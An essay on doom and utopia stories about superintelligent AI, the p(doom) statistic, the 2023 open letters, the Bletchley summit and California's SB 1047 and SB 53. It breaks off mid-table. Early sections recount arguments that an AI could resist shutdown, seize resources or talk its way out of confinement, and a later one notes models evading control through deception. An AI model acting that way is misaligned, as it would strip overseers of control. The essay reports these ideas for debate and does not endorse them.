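# Doom and utopia in the public debate on superintelligent AI, and the problem of estimating the probability of doom

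## The two stories about superintelligence, and what p(doom) means

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies now say they aim to build it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists Meta and Alibaba among them, along with Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that plans no other product. Public debate about what superintelligence would do has long centered on a doom story, in which it ends humanity, and a utopia story, in which it frees people from disease and poverty. Since 2023 many people have summarized their view as a single number, p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing a catastrophe.

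The catastrophe they have in mind is usually existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve the word "catastrophic" for harms that reach about a tenth of the world's population but allow an eventual recovery. An existential catastrophe allows no recovery, so nobody can learn from the mistake. Existential catastrophes include disempowerment, in which humans survive but permanently lose control over their future, whether through a sudden takeover or by gradually handing the economy and the state to AI systems.

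Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and a fast takeoff lasts months or a few years. Many writers use artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to mean a system that can do most tasks humans do.

### Where both stories come from

In 1951, Alan Turing raised the worry that a thinking machine might think better than people do. Even if people could still switch it off, he said, they "should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). In 1965, I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the argument that underlies both stories.

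Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so it could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes this condition along with the rest. The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the machines' ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. Forecasters of a fast takeoff have since put that assumption into equations.

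*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In an unpublished 1998 note, Good wrote that he now suspected the machine would lead to extinction, though the same argument supported both views.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented the idea at a NASA symposium in 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the world stop working. He thought Good had not followed his own argument to its disturbing conclusion, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

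Eric Drexler, a theorist of nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superintelligent machines physically, or bind them with rules, and still use their results. Vinge thought neither method would work. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would surely, over the years, come up with helpful advice for them that also set him free. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would, he thought, also make it weaker than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the dangerous kind. If confinement failed, humanity's physical extinction was one possibility. If the rules did work, he pictured a universe "filled with benevolent gods".

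The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the hopeful ending. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that the singularity would come in 2045 and expected people to merge with their machines, which would make the superintelligence partly human. Later versions of the story mostly leave out the merging but keep the cures for disease. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said of AI in interviews between 2016 and 2019 that "it will solve employment, it will solve disease, it will solve poverty". *Can Humanity Survive AI* also quotes his next sentence, in which he said it would create new problems. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in a 2024 essay that powerful AI might fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten.

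Eliezer Yudkowsky was also hopeful at first. He co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to hasten superintelligence, but later came to believe that disaster was the likely result. By the time of Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues' *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the institute's stated aim was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The paper starts from Good's idea of such an explosion and also cites Vinge and Kurzweil for it.

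The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fear its standard academic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a system's intelligence determines almost nothing about its goals, so a superintelligence could pursue something of no value to anyone. He also argued that nearly any goal gives a capable system reason to gather resources and to resist being switched off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In an interview, *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said he had wanted to draw attention to the risk and to break the problem of control into pieces that researchers could work on. His later book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about life after everything goes well.

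Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both think that people can build superintelligence, that they may do so fairly soon, and that its arrival will decide almost everything that follows. They disagree about whether it will do what people want. The fear that it will not does not assume that the AI is malicious. Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* describes the danger as an AI that becomes extremely good at achieving the wrong thing, not as the evil robots of Hollywood.

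Many people object that software has no wants and so cannot want anyone dead, but Bostrom's argument needs only a system that reliably acts to bring some result about. A chess program, for example, defends its king without wanting anything in the human sense. The mathematician Timothy Gowers made the same objection to Yudkowsky in a recorded conversation in January 2025. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) places his earlier objections among those that come to mind first and already have standard rejoinders, though he remains too uncertain to press any particular view.

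Optimists reply that developers train systems largely on human writing, correct them over many versions, and can test each version before giving it more power, rather than picking a goal at random from all possible goals. How reassuring this is depends on whether good behaviour in a weaker system carries over to a much stronger one, and on whether anyone could still correct a mistake that showed up only in the strongest. A slow takeoff would make the optimists' case much stronger by leaving time for more rounds of correction.

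Amadori and colleagues find the same disagreement among people who think mainly about national power. Adherents of what they call the "dominance doctrine" believe that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain overwhelming superiority over everyone else. Adherents of what they call the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, but expect the builders to lose control of it. Alignment alone is therefore not enough for the utopia story, because a superintelligence that faithfully obeys one government could be very bad for everyone else.

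### People who reject both stories

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute what the two stories have in common. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, so a "normal" technology can still have large effects. Before a new method affects the economy, people have to build usable products, persuade others to adopt them, and reorganise work around them. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to change the layout of their factories. Where errors can kill, as in medicine, caution and regulation slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large effects of AI to arrive over decades, with people able to correct mistakes along the way. They also doubt that AI will vastly outdo trained people at tasks such as persuasion and forecasting real events,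 which any takeover would seem to need.

Rapid progress in the laboratory does not by itself refute Narayanan and Kapoor, since much of their case concerns adoption. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that models "are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" (quoted in Scribner (2026), *Here's how AI could kill us all*), he was describing what the models can do, not how quickly the world reorganises around them. A harder objection to answer is that sufficiently capable AI might shorten the delays in adoption by designing the products and managing the reorganisation, and that a system outside human control would not have to wait for customers. Narayanan and Kapoor think the delays come from people and institutions, and that more intelligence does little to remove them. Much of their disagreement with believers in either story is about whether this is true.

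Other critics have asked why these stories appeal so strongly. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular writing on robots and AI, including Kurzweil's, follows the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypse: a flawed present, a break in history, then a perfected world in which people have new bodies. The doom story also has a break in history, but no salvation follows it. The wording of the early texts gives Geraci's argument some support. Good predicted that man would construct "the deus ex machina in his own image", and Vinge wrote of benevolent gods.

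In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a bundle of ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They find these ideologies both among people who promise utopia and among people who warn of extinction. They also argue that talk of safety and of benefiting humanity helps companies avoid answering for the harm they do now.

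A prediction can resemble a religious story and still be true. People described nuclear war in the language of Revelation, even though the warheads existed. Good's argument rests on claims about machines, so refuting it requires showing that one of those claims is false. The comparison with religion can reasonably weaken popularity as evidence, because widespread belief in a story tells us less about its truth if people readily accept stories of that kind. Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers cannot properly test a system for safety when nobody has defined what it is for. That argument does not depend on the history of ideas, and it would stand even if the rest of their case failed.

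### Where the term p(doom) came from

The suspicion that predictions of doom are religious is as old as the term "p(doom)". The term's earliest known use is in a comment that Tim Tyler, a programmer, posted in May 2009 on LessWrong, a forum of the "rationalist" community, whose members like to state their beliefs as probabilities. Tyler thought the end of the world was probably the most repeated wrong prediction of all time. He wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that they might be seeking attention. Another user answered that there were now plausible ways for the world to end.

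For years p(doom) was an inside joke, according to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*. It reached the public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. When a CBS interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and said it was between nought and 100%, then settled for "not inconceivable", according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. Soon afterwards he left Google, and his warnings became more insistent. By December, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) was explaining the term as new tech slang. The term spread again in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the probability at more than 10% for the next decade. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called it "suddenly mainstream".

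Every p(doom) figure is a subjective probability, which expresses one person's degree of confidence. A p(doom) of 20% does not mean that doom followed in a fifth of similar past cases, as *What is "p(doom)"?* points out, nor does it mean that doom is inevitable. Cosmos Institute contrasts this kind of probability with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 calculated from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation, but a subjective probability only has to be consistent with the speaker's other beliefs, so someone who gives doom a 20% chance must give its absence 80%.

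### What the published numbers measure

The best-known figures cover nearly the whole scale.

| Person | Figure | Date | Outcome | Time span | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | In print by September 2026 | "Doom", no definition | None | Scribner |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Roughly 95–100% | No date | AI wipes out humanity | None | Cosmos Institute |
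| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Upper figure from September 2025 | A catastrophic outcome | None | Scribner |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | In print by September 2026 | "Doom", no definition | None | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | August 2026 | "Doom", no definition | None | Scribner |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | In print by September 2026 | "Doom", no definition | None | Scribner |

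LeCun had put p(doom) below 0.01% in April 2024. Hinton gave his figure with the disclaimer that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess" (CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper*, 2026).

The rows of the table measure different things, so they don't rank how worried these people are. Amodei's catastrophic outcome might leave most people alive, while Yudkowsky means extinction. *Taboo P(doom)* objects to combining extinction and disempowerment in one number, since preventing them may take different measures. Some figures also assume that somebody builds superintelligence, while others allow for the chance that nobody does. The title of Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the first assumption explicit. A reader who fully accepted the book's claim, but thought governments had an even chance of permanently preventing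 anyone from building superintelligence, would have a p(doom) of about 50%.

One person's estimates can vary widely depending on which outcome counts as doom. In April 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at about 20% and the probability that most humans die also at about 20%, with some overlap between the two. He gave roughly 50% to humanity having irreversibly spoiled its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and headlines used that figure.

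Reports differ on what Hinton's 10 to 20% measures. In a 2025 interview that Fortune reported, it was the chance that AI systems "will take over". Another Fortune article gives it as the chance that AI wipes out humans once superintelligence exists. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of his October 2026 interview with the Guardian, gives it as the chance of extinction within the coming decades. In 2024 he said that he personally put the existential threat at "more than 50 percent", as quoted in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. He arrived at the lower range by allowing for the views of people who disagreed with him.

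Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in September 2026 that Hinton's number had no basis in science or research. According to 凤凰网, Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything, but wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. Figures of 10% and 20% convey that warning equally well, but the twofold difference between them matters to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention.

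## The open letters of 2023 and the first AI safety summit

Two open letters in the spring of 2023 brought the doom story, until then discussed mainly in specialist forums, to the attention of heads of government. On 1 November, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met to discuss the dangers of advanced AI at Bletchley Park, the English estate where Turing and Good had broken codes during the Second World War. Neither letter contained a probability of doom, and the governments that responded acted without one.

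### The call for a pause

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about dangerous technologies, published the first letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), in March, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on every AI laboratory to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that made any system following them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". No developer could then show that a model like GPT-4 met this standard, so anyone who took the phrase literally should have expected the pause to last much longer than six months.

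The signatories also wanted new regulators, official tracking of both very capable systems and large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. They did not want to stop AI research in general. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) adds that products already on the market could stay there.

The letter never uses the word "extinction", which was only one of several worries it raised. The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood the public with propaganda and take over even fulfilling jobs, or build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The first footnote lists Bostrom's *Superintelligence* alongside a paper on the dangers of language models co-written by Timnit Gebru, a critic of both stories. The letter ends with a mild version of the utopia story,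 a long "AI summer" in which people enjoy the benefits of the systems they already have.

Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, and by 5 May there were 27,565. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, Elon Musk, and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes the chief executive of Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, whose companies would have had to pause. The letter's footnotes cite a report by Joseph Carlsmith that estimates the risk, but the letter does not give his figure.

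### One sentence on extinction

The second letter asked for much less and attracted more powerful signatories. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a statement of only 22 words. Its signatories held that the world should make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the signatories, together with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but no leader from Meta signed.

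The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might help. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement posted online the same day, expresses the hope of moving the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can hold in public without seeming eccentric. A statement with no demands suits that purpose well, and it also let the heads of AI laboratories sign while continuing to train models.

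The sentence ranks reducing the risk of extinction as a priority but doesn't estimate how large the risk is. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 0.1% could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50%, because even a 0.1% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to eight million expected deaths. The Center for AI Safety blurred this distinction in its press release, whose headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". In October, The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) attributed much the same comparison to the British prime minister, who had only read out the original sentence.

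### From the statement to Bletchley

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was the first of two leaders to quote the statement in full that autumn. In her *2023 State of the Union Address* to the European Parliament on 13 September, von der Leyen (2023) proposed a global panel on the risks and benefits of AI, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. She also urged Parliament to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, and offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers to train their models.

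Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted the statement on 26 October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) described a loss of control to superintelligence as a danger only "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", and told people not to lose sleep over it. He argued that leaders still had to act, because the consequences would be so serious and many of the developers were giving the warning. Since only the developers were testing their systems for safety, he announced an AI Safety Institute inside government that would test those systems too.

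However, Sunak refused to "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The pause letter had cited the same lack of understanding as a reason for developers to stop until they knew more, whereas Sunak wanted the government to learn more while developers carried on. His plan makes sense if dangerous systems are still some way off, or if testers can recognise one in time, but it is much harder to defend if a single training run could produce a system that nobody can control.

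On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order that went further than anything in Sunak's speech. It required American developers to report to the government on the most powerful models they trained, including safety test results. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, several times the usual estimates for GPT-4. The order defined the models of concern by what they might do, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. It also covered discrimination, privacy and the treatment of workers.

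The Bletchley summit opened two days later. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants, among them the United States and China, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They did not use the word "extinction"; the closest they came was a reference to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The vaguer wording presumably made it easier for rival governments to sign the same text. The participants agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop national policies that might differ by country, and to meet again in 2024, but the text placed no obligations on companies.

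### What the letters changed

The letters' effect on leaders' vocabulary is easy to document, since two leaders read the same sentence aloud, but their effect on institutions is harder to separate from that of ChatGPT, which had already shown millions of people what a language model could do. Sunak's government announced its £100 million AI taskforce in April, before the extinction statement, and the summit in June, about a week after it. That timing is consistent with influence but doesn't prove it. During the summit, the United States said it would create its own safety institute (Privacy Laws & Business, 2023, *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI*). The expert panel that Sunak had proposed later produced the International AI Safety Report under Bengio, who had signed both letters.

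No major laboratory paused training, and no government imposed a moratorium. A laboratory that stopped alone would have lost ground to the others, and nobody had a way to check that all of them had stopped. Musk, the best-known signatory, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. Some of the letter's lesser demands fared better. The reporting rules in Biden's order look much like the tracking of powerful systems and computing power that the signatories had requested. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

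### The argument that delay costs lives

Marc Andreessen, who created the first widely used web browser and co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in AI, published a 7,000-word reply to predictions of AI doom in June 2023. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). Shin (2023) had earlier summarised the essay's promise as a utopia of shared wealth and very high productivity. Every child would have a patient AI tutor, and every scientist and doctor a tireless AI assistant.

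In that essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) described AI as a technology that people own and control like any other, and called the fear that it will decide to kill everyone a mistake about what software is. Bostrom's argument does not depend on software wanting anything, so this objection does not refute it. Andreessen's stronger objection was about evidence. He asked what observation would prove the fear wrong, or warn people that the danger was close, and thought believers could answer only that nobody can prove it won't happen.

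Andreessen also suspected some of their motives. He compared them to the American campaigners for the prohibition of alcohol, who included both sincere Baptists and bootleggers who stood to profit from a ban. In AI, he thought, the bootleggers were company heads who hoped for regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. His suspicion is reasonable, since three such heads had just signed the extinction statement. But his own firm stood to gain from light regulation, and neither side's interests show whether the danger is real.

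In October, Andreessen (2023) turned the essay's optimism into a moral accusation in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argued that technology had repeatedly overcome serious problems, with the Green Revolution reducing starvation and vaccines controlling pandemics. He cited the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors capture only about 2% of the value they create, with the rest going to everyone else. He regarded AI as a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire in war. Slowing it down, he argued, would therefore let people die whom it would have saved, which he called "a form of murder". He blamed the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should be shown to be safe before people use it, for holding back nuclear power and depriving the world of abundant clean energy.

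The strength of this argument is that it counts the harm of doing nothing, which is easy to overlook because nobody can name the patients whom a missing drug would have cured. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, and a pause delayed this benefit by six months, some three million more people would die, since about 60 million people die each year. Three million is about 0.04% of the people now alive, so a pause that lowered the probability of human extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, even without counting future generations. If the pause did not lower the risk at all, those three million deaths would bring no gain. The inputs are invented, but the comparison suggests that whether a pause is worthwhile depends a good deal on how much it would lower the risk, which neither Andreessen nor the open letter tried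 to estimate.

A writer for Fortune (2023) objected that hardly anyone was calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and that Andreessen had left out the lives AI might end. The pause letter indeed covered only models larger than GPT-4. Andreessen could answer that the larger general-purpose models are the most likely to speed up medicine. If so, a pause would slow medical progress even if it exempted medical AI.

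Andreessen denied being a utopian, though he expected an "intelligence takeoff" and thought the world's population could easily reach 50 billion. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that he too had the ear of a lawmaker, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, who had invited him to a forum on AI that month. It also mentioned a third camp, many of them academics, who dismissed both his position and the call for a pause as hype.

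The open letters did not give a probability of doom. In November 2023 the hosts of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom). Khan said she had to stay an optimist, and put it at about 15%. That is the middle of the 10 to 20% range that Hinton gives as a warning, but it can seem optimistic because some people who discuss p(doom) give figures close to 100%. Khan did not specify an outcome or a date, so it is unclear whether she and Hinton disagreed about the danger.

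### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics in the third camp thought both stories drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing, such as biased decisions, disinformation and lost jobs. In June 2023 the journal Nature ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and *Big bang, low bar* replies to it. On the eve of the summit, Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' complaints that the government was still too focused on speculative catastrophes. The House of Lords later called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites the Lords' view and argues that wealthy countries' concern with future suffering can leave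 them ignorant of present suffering in poorer ones.

The charge depends on a chain of causes, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers several versions of it and doubts most of the links. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which made people more afraid. The paper accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, but questions whether talk of extinction made those executives prominent.

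The best direct evidence concerns ordinary readers. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data so that any later change would be visible.

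They assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines and their opening lines on a single topic, either AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

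On a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 in February and 0.25 in June. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 in February and 0.12 in June, although a change as small as June's could easily be chance. If people had a fixed amount of worry, their ratings for present harms should have fallen. The February result fits *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post arguing that one fear about AI usually increases others. In June, all four groups considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

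One contrary result came in May, when people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for this, the May result just missed the threshold (p = 0.051). The June experiment found a rise of 0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The p-value reported for that rise implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so the June data are hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the one in May.

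Reading a few headlines does not seem to make people care less about present harms. Months of coverage might have a different effect, which a single sitting cannot reveal. We can also infer little from the experiments about lawmakers, journalists or funders, who have to divide limited attention. Participants can rate one risk higher without rating another lower, but a committee that spends an afternoon on extinction has less time for biased hiring software. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

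The documents of 2023 give some support to the charge that concern about extreme risks draws institutions' attention away from existing harms. The participants at Bletchley acknowledged bias, privacy and fairness and welcomed work on them in other forums, while giving most of their own agenda to the most advanced models. But Biden's order dealt with both discrimination and extreme risks, Sunak wanted his institute to examine both, and the European Union continued with an AI Act aimed largely at existing uses. A better test would compare hearings, budgets and news coverage before and after May 2023. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, still describes the matter as contested and notes that the experiments leave open questions about agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention.

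Two later studies address related questions but do not repeat the experiments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026 to see how their views of existential risk shifted, so it concerns persuasion more than distraction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce sustained public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot easily connect the warnings to their own lives. If they are right, campaigners who want governments to prevent extinction may do better to talk about present harms.

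## California's vetoed safety bill and the turn to opportunity, 2024 to mid-2026

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take care to prevent catastrophes. One of the bill's sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that had published the one-sentence statement on extinction. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. A year later he signed a much weaker successor, SB 53. Between the veto and the signing, the American and British governments had largely shifted from talking about AI safety to talking about opportunity.

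### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Biden's executive order had set the same computing threshold. In an analysis of an earlier draft, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that computing, so the bill was aimed at the next generation.

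The bill's central term was "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that a model had helped someone make or use. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, either from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. These thresholds were far short of extinction, and a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify if it did enough damage.

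Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol explaining how it would test for dangerous abilities. The developer could not have released the model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million, the limit for a first violation would have been $10 million.

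Under the bill, developers would have used tests, among other things, to judge whether a particular model posed an unreasonable risk of a defined kind of harm. That judgement involves probability, but neither complying with the bill nor voting for it required an estimate of p(doom).

### The charge of science fiction

Many opponents argued as though the bill depended on the doom story. In Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* (2024), a spokesman for the technology industry group complained that the bill had "more in common with Blade Runner or The Terminator than the real world". In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), eight organisations urged a veto, called the harms "entirely theoretical" and cited research concluding that language models pose no existential threat. Even if correct, that research does not answer the concern about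 weapons that they had just quoted from the bill, because a model can help somebody make a weapon without itself threatening humanity.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2024), made a more careful case. She too thought the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected demonstrable risks such as discrimination and misinformation. Two of her other objections did not depend on the probability of extinction. The standard tests that developers would need did not yet exist, and a company liable for what others did with its model might stop releasing models for anyone to download and modify.

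Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that whatever one thought of "Terminator" scenarios, "those risks are not the focus of this legislation". He was worried about new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid, and he listed nine other pending bills on deepfakes, discrimination and similar harms. He was right about the bill's text, but his opponents had grounds for connecting it to extinction, because the Assembly committee's analysis had quoted both open letters of 2023 and called regulation "especially urgent" with regard to existential risks.

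Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They argued that if the risks really were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This is a good answer to complaints about liability, since a company pays nothing for a disaster that never happens, but a weaker one to complaints about audits and paperwork, which cost the same whether or not the danger is real.

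The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the extinction statement, but their companies took different positions on the bill. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that regulation should be left to the federal government and that the bill would drive companies out of California, according to Fortune (2024). Google and Meta expressed concerns in letters to Wiener, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED noted that many industry figures who now dismissed the worries as science fiction had previously raised safety concerns. Someone can consistently fear extinction and think a single state is the wrong regulator, though Wiener could fairly reply that Congress had passed almost no major technology legislation in decades.

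In Anthropic's letter to Newsom (2024), Dario Amodei judged that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He expected serious misuse of AI in cyberattacks or biology to become possible within perhaps one to three years. He also thought the bill's supporters had been slow to see how much opposition unnecessary burdens would create. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, asked whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry" (Lovely, 2024).

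### Newsom's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

His main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one used the model for critical decisions or in a high-risk setting. He wrote that any solution had to rest on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do and how quickly they are changing, and he pointed to guidance the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing.

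The demand for evidence is reasonable, but it is hard to apply to a harm that has not yet happened. Experiments can show that a model gives useful advice to an amateur biologist, but not how many people will die as a result. A legislature that insisted on knowing this before acting would have to wait for a catastrophe, which Newsom said it must not do.

### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom Fortune had listed among SB 1047's critics. In June 2025 the group recommended that companies disclose more about their models' risks, partly because tobacco companies had concealed what they knew about cancer. Wiener turned many of the recommendations into SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called "much narrower than its predecessor".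 Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
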